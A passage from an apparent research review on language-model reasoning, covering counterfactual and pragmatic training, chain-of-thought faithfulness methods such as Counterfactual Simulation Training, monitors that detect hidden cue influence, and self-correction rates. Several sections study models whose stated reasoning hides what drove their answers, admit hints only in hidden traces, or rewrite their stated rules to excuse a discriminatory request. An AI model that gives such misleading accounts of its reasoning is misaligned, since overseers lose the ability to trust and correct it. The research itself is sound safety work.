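A model that improves on counterfactual questions may have become better at inferring hidden facts, or it may just have had more practice at reasoning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tested these explanations for abductive reasoning, the first of Pearl's steps. It trained models on either abductive problems or a mixture of deductive and general problems, with a similar number of examples and the same training budget. On tasks outside the training data, Qwen3-4B averaged 49.9 after the abductive problems and 43.2 after the mixture. A second model averaged 50.6 after the abductive problems and 45.1 after the mixture. The advantage of abductive training therefore came from more than additional practice at reasoning.

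The most direct test of counterfactual reasoning on a different kind of problem uses implied meaning. Suppose someone asks a friend whether a film was good, and the friend says the popcorn was nice. If she had liked the film, she would probably have said so, which suggests that she didn't. The listener infers her opinion by comparing what she said with what she would have said if she had thought differently.

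*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason in this way without human labels. The model writes short scenarios and questions, then answers them with a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said. An untrained copy of the model judges the answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the accepted reasoning without the special prompt, and GRPO then rewards answers that the judge accepts.

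Park and colleagues also trained a control model through the same stages, but with a prompt that asked it to consider context and implied meaning without comparing alternatives. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Test | Original model | Control | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (several kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Ludwig (indirect yes-or-no replies) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
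| MetoQA (what a figurative name refers to) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

The full method improved accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, and the control by 3.0. Practising on questions about implied meaning therefore accounts for more than half of the gain on its own. The remaining 2.5 points are uncertain. Judging from the reported percentages, the PragMega test appears to have 169 questions, so the two methods differed there by only two answers. Park and colleagues repeated the full method three times with similar results, but they report only one run of the control.

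They also sorted the wrong answers on PragMega by type. After the full training, errors where the model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, and errors with figurative language or humor fell from 8 to 4. Conclusions that the context didn't support and failures to connect one part of a conversation with another did not become less common. Considering what a speaker could have said helps a model recognize meaning beyond the literal words, but the model still has to check its interpretation against the rest of the conversation.

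This breakdown compares the trained models with the original ones, not with the control, so it doesn't show how much of each drop came from considering alternatives. Park and colleagues found that the types of error that fell most were those where the models' reasoning had become more counterfactual. That fits their explanation, but the finding is based on five types of error, and GPT-4.1-mini both labelled the errors and scored the reasoning.

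Scores on tests of abilities other than language understanding changed little. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6% to 70.7% and the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 72.9% to 75.1%. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model stayed at 80.0% and the larger at 83.3%. The mathematics tests counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, so a change in how often a single attempt succeeds might not have affected these scores.

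## Making stated reasoning predict answers to altered questions

Altered questions can also test whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true. Someone reads the model's reasoning for one question, predicts its answer to an altered version, and then asks the model the altered question to check the prediction. This test doesn't require the model to carry out counterfactual inference in Pearl's sense.

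Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Reading the reasoning alone can't establish whether it is faithful, so researchers often measure simulatability, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning can predict the model's answers to altered questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that faithfulness and simulatability can differ. A model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of how it works, but no person could use them to predict an answer.

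### Plausible explanations that mislead

In one of their examples, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that pork is uncommon in Morocco for religious reasons because most people there are Muslim. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 said it isn't. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, so a reviewer who saw only the first question and its answer would probably approve of it.

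Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with a score called precision. A language model writes altered questions, and people infer from the explanation how the original model will answer each one. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's real answers, leaving out questions that the explanation doesn't settle. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its explanations more informative.

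Those models are old, and more recent evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it evaluated helped a second model predict the first one's behaviour. It introduced a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using both human readers and language models.

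### Training later answers to fit an explanation

An early training method used the explanation for one question to determine the answers to others. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read a question and an explanation and write follow-up questions that the explanation would answer. Claude 2 answered them consistently with the explanation. They then finetuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the resulting examples.

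Explanation-consistency fine-tuning keeps a model's first explanation whether or not it is true. In the paper's own example, if the explanation for "Can sparrows fly?" is that all birds can fly, the consistent answer to "Can penguins fly?" is yes. Deductive Closure Training, described earlier, could have rejected the claim about all birds.

On four datasets used in training, consistency, the share of answers that matched a reader's expectations, rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.8%. On seven other datasets, consistency rose from 76.1% to 79.4% and average accuracy from 66.5% to 68.8%, though accuracy fell on three of them. Datasets with larger gains in consistency did not tend to have larger gains in accuracy (the correlation was 0.001).

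Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from the stronger models that wrote the training data. When Chen, Singh and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write its own training data for one dataset, the model's consistency rose by 4.4% but its accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead keep the model's answer and change the reasoning that leads to it. Their method, CST, works as follows:

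1. A program creates pairs of questions. In one set of experiments, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In another, a language model alters the question more freely, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
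4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning without changing the answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes faithful responses more probable and misleading ones less probable. The process then repeats with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

If the model answers A to a plain question but B when told that a professor favours B, the rewritten reasoning contains an argument for A, then a statement that the model will defer to the professor, and finally the answer B. If the professor's view didn't change the answer, the reasoning includes a statement that it had no influence.

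Leaving out a small constant that prevents numerical errors, the loss for one pair of responses is

L = −R × log p(faithful response) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(misleading response))

Each p is the model's probability of writing that response to the first question, and R is a weight. The first term works like the BCT loss described earlier. With R = 1, a misleading response adds 0.92 to the loss if its probability is 90% and 0.04 if it is 10%. Probabilities of whole responses are much smaller in practice, but training moves them in the same directions.

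R rises to 5 when adding the reasoning to the answer changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Hase and Potts also train the model on some of its existing answers to the second questions, which discourages it from changing those answers to become more predictable.

### Measuring whether a reader can detect a cue

With cues, the simulator in effect has to detect whether the cue changed the answer. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because most cues have no effect. The cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on only 16% of MMLU questions, so a simulator that always predicted no change would be right 84% of the time.

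They use the G-mean instead:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the monitor detects. The false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it flags as influenced. A monitor that never reports an influence has a recall of zero, and therefore a G-mean of zero.

On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, CST raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false positives below 3%. Assuming a 3% false positive rate both before and after training, the G-mean rises from √(0.12 × 0.97), or about 34%, to √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 92%. This 58-point gain is larger than the 31 to 48 points the paper reports across its four main datasets, including SNLI, so the recall figures may come from a particular run rather than the average.

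On MMLU, the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b rose by about 35 points, which the paper's abstract mislabels as accuracy points. A simulator that saw only the model's answer hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. The paper's printed prompt for this model has it choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, which may have made its original explanations unusually uninformative. But training also raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B, which was prompted to reason, by 36 points. Describing the test in that model's prompt raised it by only 11.

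The skill carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU questions with cues, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions from three other datasets.

### Where the method helps less

On general alterations, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. This overstates the effect on reasoning, because on two of the four main datasets a simulator that saw only the answers also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict even without its explanations. On MMLU, accuracy on general alterations did not improve.

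One likely reason is that the model can't tell which part of the question will change. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue only in the second question, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It guessed, and might discuss an answer marked in a comment when the altered question contained a professor's opinion.

CST also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues that opposed one. The model fitted its training examples for opposing cues perfectly, so the rewriting worked, but what it learned didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts suggest that this may be because language models have difficulty with negation.

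Rewriting made training about five times as fast. It brought gpt-oss-120b to a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone, which had to find faithful reasoning among eight sampled responses, took more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it about the same length. The advantage depends on how often rewriting succeeds. It nearly always succeeded for cues, but at most 70% to 80% of the time for general alterations, so Hase and Potts combined it with 16 sampled responses per question for those alterations.

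### Other ways to train disclosure

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which also rewrites reasoning to admit a cue's influence. VFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning in which it may earn a high reward by following a cue to a wrong answer. It aims to make the model disclose that it is exploiting the cue, not to stop it from doing so. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a post for Scale AI, Siegel (2025) reports that VFT increased transparency from 11% to 94%.

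Hase and Potts found that on MMLU, VFT raised the G-mean by 5 points and CST raised it by 27. CST had better recall and fewer false positives. VFT trains only on examples where the model should admit an influence, while CST also includes examples where it should deny one. The comparison apparently tested fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning that is meant to follow VFT, so it doesn't contradict Siegel's figure.

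A model may also be able to detect an influence on its answer without mentioning it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or a user's opinion into questions. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

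They first fine-tuned two models with eight billion parameters to predict whether an insertion had changed their answers. The correlation between the predictions and the truth rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models still rarely mentioned the influence when explaining their answers. Reinforcement learning worked better. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it then reached 0.664. Training on one type of insertion transferred weakly or not at all to the other.

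A model could also earn this reward by learning to ignore the insertions and never mentioning them. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to report an influence or to resist it.

### Honest reports of wrong answers

One question in Hase and Potts asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun had twice the mass. The pull would double, but a comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before CST, gpt-oss-120b stated only that the marked answer was correct. After CST, it worked out that the pull would double and noted that the comment seemed physically wrong. It still chose the marked answer, on the grounds that it had to follow the comment.

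The second response is more faithful but just as wrong. CST trains the model to write responses like this, because the rewriter has to keep the original answer. In the cue experiments, 80% of the cues pointed to a wrong option, so many of the rewritten examples ended in errors. Increasing the weight R above 5 can make a model follow cues more often, since it puts more emphasis on examples in which the cue determined the answer. Hase and Potts chose 5 partly because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. BCT, by contrast, trains the model to stop following cues rather than to report following them.

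Accuracy on questions without cues showed little sign of improving either, and usually fell by one or two points. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b trained on science questions with cues and was tested on harder ones from other sources. Its accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%, while the G-mean on the training subject rose from 61.3% to 83.7%. Hase and Potts didn't reward correct answers during training, and they expect that doing so would prevent the small losses.

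*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar separation in arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time during training. A model could score about 75% by copying the hints, and ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the methods meant to make reasoning more faithful levelled off near that score. Overall accuracy couldn't show which models had learned to calculate, so the researchers also measured how often each model followed a wrong hint.

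Faithful reasoning can still help someone else correct the answer. In the example about Mars, a reader can see that the model had worked out the right answer and why it gave a different one. A developer could also use a monitor to flag answers that depend on a cue, then ask those questions again without the cue. This would fix errors caused by the cue, but not stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the cue. If the model also states that the cue had no influence, the simulator can predict its answer perfectly.

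The reader also has to see the part of the output that contains the admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces (the reasoning written before the response) but in none of its final answers.

### Changing the rule or changing the behaviour

A mismatch between what a model says it does and what it does can be removed from either side. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested both options. Their method prompts the model for a general description of its behaviour and, separately, for responses to particular requests. Explanation training changes the description to fit the responses, and behaviour training changes the responses to fit the description. The combined loss is

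L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

so λ = 0 trains only explanations, λ = 1 trains only behaviour, and λ = 0.5 trains both.

They first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. It then had to state the chance of heads for coins whose flips it had learned to imitate but whose chances it had never been told. The reward was the average log-probability of its own flips under the stated chance. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 70% scores −0.61, stating 50% scores −0.69 and stating 30% scores −0.95.

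On ten coins left out of this stage, the match between stated and generated chances, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model that had learned the true chances of the other coins did about as well, at 0.62. The stated chances also became closer to the true ones, because the model had already learned to generate roughly the right proportion of heads. If it had generated the wrong proportion, explanation training would have taught it to report the wrong chance.

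The second task was refusing harmful requests. The model wrote a rule for each category of request, and eight judges, all versions of the same model prompted with different moral views, scored whether its responses followed the rule. For the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The table also gives the normalized simulatability gain on a separate set of borderline requests, and how often the model complied with harmful requests on the HarmBench test.

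| Training | Refused when the rule predicts refusal | Simulatability gain | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanations only | 92% | 0.81 | Below 15% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much better at predicting behaviour, while behaviour training made the model safer. The negative gain after behaviour training is partly due to how the measure works. The model had become more cautious in general, so Gemini could predict its responses better without a rule, and there was less room for a rule to help. The model also refused more harmless requests, about 10%, up from between 1% and 3% before training. Its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions stayed within about two points of the original 62% in every setting.

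One example shows how explanation training can remove a contradiction without correcting the behaviour. A user asks the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. The model's original rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things such as suicide methods, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures.

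All eight judges accepted the new rule as consistent with the response, although their instructions told them to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. The revised rule is a more accurate warning about what the model will do. But a developer looking only at the consistency score would see it rise from 0 to 1 in both cases.

Rules can also become consistent by becoming vague. In early versions, Pres and colleagues found that the model often gave the same principle, such as "be safe", for every category. They then asked for specific criteria and used several judges with conflicting views, so that a vague rule would be less likely to satisfy all of them. These changes worked poorly for Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request. Its responses gave almost no evidence about when it would refuse, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

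## Finding and repairing an error in an answer already given

Self-correction, in which a model reviews and tries to fix an answer it has already written, can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

### Two rates that decide whether review helps

Let A be the model's accuracy before the review. Let k be the chance that it keeps a right answer, and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after the review is

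A′ = A × k + (1 − A) × r

The review spoils a share A × (1 − k) of all answers and repairs a share (1 − A) × r. It therefore helps only if

(1 − A) × r > A × (1 − k)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a review of its answers keeps 90% of the right ones (k) and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (r). The review repairs 6 wrong answers but spoils 7 right ones, so accuracy falls to 69%. If k rises to 97% and r stays the same, the review spoils only about 2 right answers, and accuracy rises to 73.9%. But if r also falls to 5%, accuracy is 69.4%, slightly below the 70% without review.

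Consistency training can change both rates. A model that gives the same answer every time it sees a question will keep its right answers on review, but it will also keep its wrong ones, so r is close to zero for stable errors. The net effect depends on the model's accuracy before review. At 70% accuracy, a one-point rise in k adds 0.7 points to final accuracy and a one-point fall in r subtracts 0.3. At 95% accuracy, the figures are 0.95 and 0.05. Keeping answers fixed therefore helps more on questions the model usually gets right and does more harm on hard ones.

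Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, introduced these two rates and measured them for eleven models. Their review prompt simply asked the question again. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy before | k | r | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 84.0% |
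| GLM4-9B-Chat | 64.9% | 87.9% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 61.2% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected nearly a quarter of its wrong answers and kept almost all of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had so few wrong answers to correct that it made fewer corrections than new errors.

A high r, the share of wrong answers that become correct after review, doesn't prove that a model found its errors. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half. If it ignores its first answers and solves every question again, its accuracy stays at 70%, but k, the share of correct answers that stay correct, is about 76%, and r is about 57%. A fairer test compares review with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

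Yang and colleagues also tried two other review prompts with Llama3-8B-Instruct. One encouraged the model to be confident in its answer, and the other encouraged it to look for errors. Averaged over three sets of questions, the confidence prompt raised k from 90.9% to 96.2% but cut r from 29.3% to 14.6%. The error-seeking prompt raised r to 48.7% but cut k to 67.8%. The paper prints r for the error-seeking prompt on MMLU as 26.0%, but its own average implies 36.0%. With that correction, putting the rates for each set into the formula gives these accuracies:

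| Review prompt | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Ask again | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Encourage confidence | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Look for errors | 69.1% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

Looking for errors made the model less accurate on all three datasets. On BoolQ, the model changed 62% of its wrong answers but also 45% of its right ones.

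### What happens after repeated reviews

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the model to several rounds of review. In each round, the model sees only its latest answer. If k and r stay the same throughout, accuracy after t rounds is

Aₜ = U − (k − r)ᵗ × (U − A₀), where U = r / (1 − k + r)

Here A₀ is the initial accuracy. As long as k is greater than r, the last term shrinks with each round, so accuracy approaches U wherever it started. A model that starts above U therefore gets worse with each round, even though the paper calls U an upper bound. The condition for a single review to help is the same as A < U.

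These are the results for the three cases in the earlier example, all starting at 70%:

| k | r | After 1 review | After 5 reviews | Limit (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| 97% | 20% | 73.9% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| 97% | 5% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 62.5% |

The model with rates of 97% and 5% is slightly more accurate than the one with 90% and 20% after one review, and still is after five. But because it rarely repairs an answer it has spoiled, its accuracy eventually levels off about four points below the other model's, which a test with only a few rounds would not show.

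Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated k and r from one review and used them to predict the next rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results over five rounds. They also set Llama3-8B-Instruct's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by supplying the first answers, and the model approached the same final accuracy each time.

The assumption of constant rates may not hold everywhere. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of repairing one third of its errors and never repairs the rest. Then r is 20% in the first round but only 10% in the second. Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but the eight models tested were all older and had no reasoning mode.

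The formula also shows why a reliable outside check is useful. If a checker stops the process whenever the answer is right, k is 100% and accuracy approaches 100%, provided that r is above zero for every question. With r at 20%, a model that starts at 70% accuracy reaches about 90% after five rounds. This requires something other than the model that can recognise a right answer, and Yang and colleagues note that some earlier work on self-correction relied on such a checker.

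### From early failures to later evidence

The best-known negative result is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested models that wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it. According to the summary in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), these models struggled to correct their reasoning and often became less accurate when the critique prompt gave them no helpful information.

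A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself rather than prompting it to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, points out that such methods produce self-correction without showing what drives it. A model might fail to fix an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows.

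To separate these explanations, Tsui put the same error in two places. In one test, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and then gives the answer as 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%, so these models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message.

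Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median response contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while in one dataset written by reasoning models, it contains 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. Most of the test questions were about mathematics but fewer than 2% of these examples were, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking its work.

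Every item in Tsui's test sets contains an error, so the scores measure r but not k, and don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The inserted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to fix the others, in which case a prompt to check again wouldn't help.

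Silver and colleagues tested recovery within a single solution. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model continued without any sign that the text had changed. One problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with the wrong rate, then wrote that this rate contradicted the problem and corrected it. The table gives accuracy with and without an inserted error.

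| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, with error | MATH500, no error | MATH500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues conclude that ordinary models can correct themselves better than earlier work suggested. The results support this for the larger models, though even they usually failed to recover on GSM8K. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to its normal accuracy. QwQ's recovery also depended on the style of the text. Its accuracy on GSM8K when the solution contained an error fell from 66.4% to 24.0% if another model had begun the solution.

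As in Tsui's experiment, the inserted errors may have been unusually easy to find. A model can catch a wrong overtime rate by rereading the problem, but if it has misread the problem, rereading may produce the same misunderstanding.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Some methods use only the model's own knowledge, while others look up information or run code. One method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, raised average accuracy across several models from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA questions normally have four options, so 18.6% is worse than guessing, and part of the GPQA gain may come from answers that were easier to score.

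Tie and colleagues report that reasoning models gained little from additional correction. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy barely changed on most tasks. This example is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because Tsui treated a version of DeepSeek-V3 as a model without reasoning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved considerably on most CorrectBench tasks.

Small gains may be due more to high initial accuracy than to the type of model. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones with chain-of-verification, a method in which the model checks its own response. On GPQA, it repaired 31.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of right ones. Its initial accuracy was 32.3%, so the formula predicts a rise to 51.1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it repaired 52.1% and spoiled 6.7%. Both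 rates are better, but initial accuracy was already 88.3%, so the formula predicts a rise to only 88.5%.

Chain-of-verification also used more computation, averaging 2,019 tokens per problem on 150 MATH problems, compared with 791 for a plain prompt. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 75.0%. Tie and colleagues compared the methods with a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, but not with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so extra samples alone might have produced some of the gain.

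### Using rephrased questions to locate the error

A general instruction to review an answer doesn't specify which step to check. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) use rephrased questions to find where a solution most likely went wrong. They call the word or part of a word at that point a critical token, because the tokens that follow depend heavily on it.

In one example from Shi and colleagues, 10,000 people watch a basketball match and 7,000 of them are men. The rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model assumes all 3,000 remaining people are women and calculates that there are 15,000 children. When Shi and colleagues replace "women" with "remaining" early in the solution, the model then divides the 3,000 people into women and children and correctly calculates that there are 2,500 children.

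Their method, Paraphrastic Probing and Consistency Verification (PPCV), works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution to the original question and, for mathematics problems, four paraphrases of the question.
2. A program places the original solution after each paraphrase. At every position, it compares the token in the solution with the token that the model would now consider most likely.
3. Where the two differ, it subtracts the probability of the existing token from that of the preferred one. The position with the largest difference under any paraphrase becomes the critical token.
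4. The program cuts the solution at that position and tries ten tokens there, including the original. The model completes each version for the original question and for all four paraphrases, which makes 50 completions.
5. For each of the ten tokens, the program counts how many paraphrases lead to the same answer as the original question. It selects the answer with the most matches and breaks ties in favour of agreement with less similar paraphrases.

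For example, if the model, after reading a paraphrase, gives "remaining" a probability of 60% at some position and the existing word "women" only 15%, that position scores 0.45. Steps 2 and 3 are quick because the model doesn't generate new text.

Shi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They also tested variants of the method to measure the effect of each part.

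| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 77.4% | 31.0% | 58.9% |
| Majority vote, 48 samples | 80.6% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Majority vote across paraphrases | 83.6% | 40.6% | 61.6% |
| PPCV, with a random position instead of the critical token | 82.1% | 42.1% | 75.7% |
| PPCV, with a majority vote instead of paraphrase agreement | 87.2% | 48.2% | 86.2% |
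| Full PPCV | 88.2% | 50.0% | 88.3% |

PPCV beat the 48-sample vote by 12.2 points on MATH500, a fair comparison because the two use similar amounts of computation. Rephrasing was more useful for finding the error than for choosing the final answer. On MATH500, using the critical token instead of a random position added 7.9 points, while using paraphrase agreement instead of a majority vote added 1.8.

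However, the baseline scores are surprisingly low. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the same model scored about 53% on MATH500 before any training, higher than PPCV's 50%. The prompt, a length limit or the way the program read the answers may have lowered the scores here. If so, PPCV may have gained partly by avoiding those problems.

Results for other models varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 14.6% on MATH500 with PPCV and 14.2% with the majority vote. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B improved from 30.0% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 23.7% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Each of these competitions has only 30 problems.

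PPCV doesn't need gold labels to answer a question, but Shi and colleagues used problems with known answers to refine the instruction for writing paraphrases. On GSM8K, the method took about six to eight times as long as a single chain of thought. Shi and colleagues argue that PPCV doesn't change right answers because these tend to stay the same after rephrasing, but they give only one example and don't report k separately.

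The method can also miss errors that the model repeats when a question is paraphrased. In a test on GSM8K problems, more than 90% of completions with a right answer matched the answer to at least one of five paraphrases, but so did about 30% of those with a wrong answer. If the model misreads every version of a question in the same way, its preferred tokens may not change at the faulty step, and the final comparison will also select the wrong answer.

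### Training on critiques that suppose a step is wrong

PPCV finds a doubtful step by comparing probabilities, without asking the model to criticise its work. Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, instead trains a model on critiques of its own solutions. The method, CSQ, has these steps:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. A second prompt asks it to pick the earliest step that is likely to be wrong and to describe how the reasoning would change if that step were wrong.
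3. The model checks its explanation and, if it finds a fault, solves the problem differently.
4. Training rewards the original and revised solutions, and a form of GRPO makes the better ones more probable.

The prompt in the second step presents the solution as the work of another model. Tsui's results suggest that this may help, since models corrected more errors when the errors didn't appear in their own responses.

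If a critique assumes that an answer contains an error, the revision can make a correct answer wrong, so the reward has to discourage unnecessary changes. Each solution earns 1 if it matches the gold label. A revised solution earns another 0.7 if it is right and the original was wrong, and a solution loses 0.2 if it changes the problem or becomes incoherent. If the original is wrong and one of two revisions is right, the rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, and subtracting their average gives scores of −0.57, +1.13 and −0.57. If the original is right and one of the two revisions is wrong, each right solution scores +0.33 and the wrong one scores −0.67. Training therefore encourages corrections and discourages changes that introduce errors, but it needs gold labels to distinguish the two.

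The paper's abstract claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points over chain-of-thought prompting on three groups of mathematics tests. The detailed results cover only GSM8K and are much smaller:

| Model | Critiques per problem | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 2 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2 | 2.53 or 2.70, in different tables |
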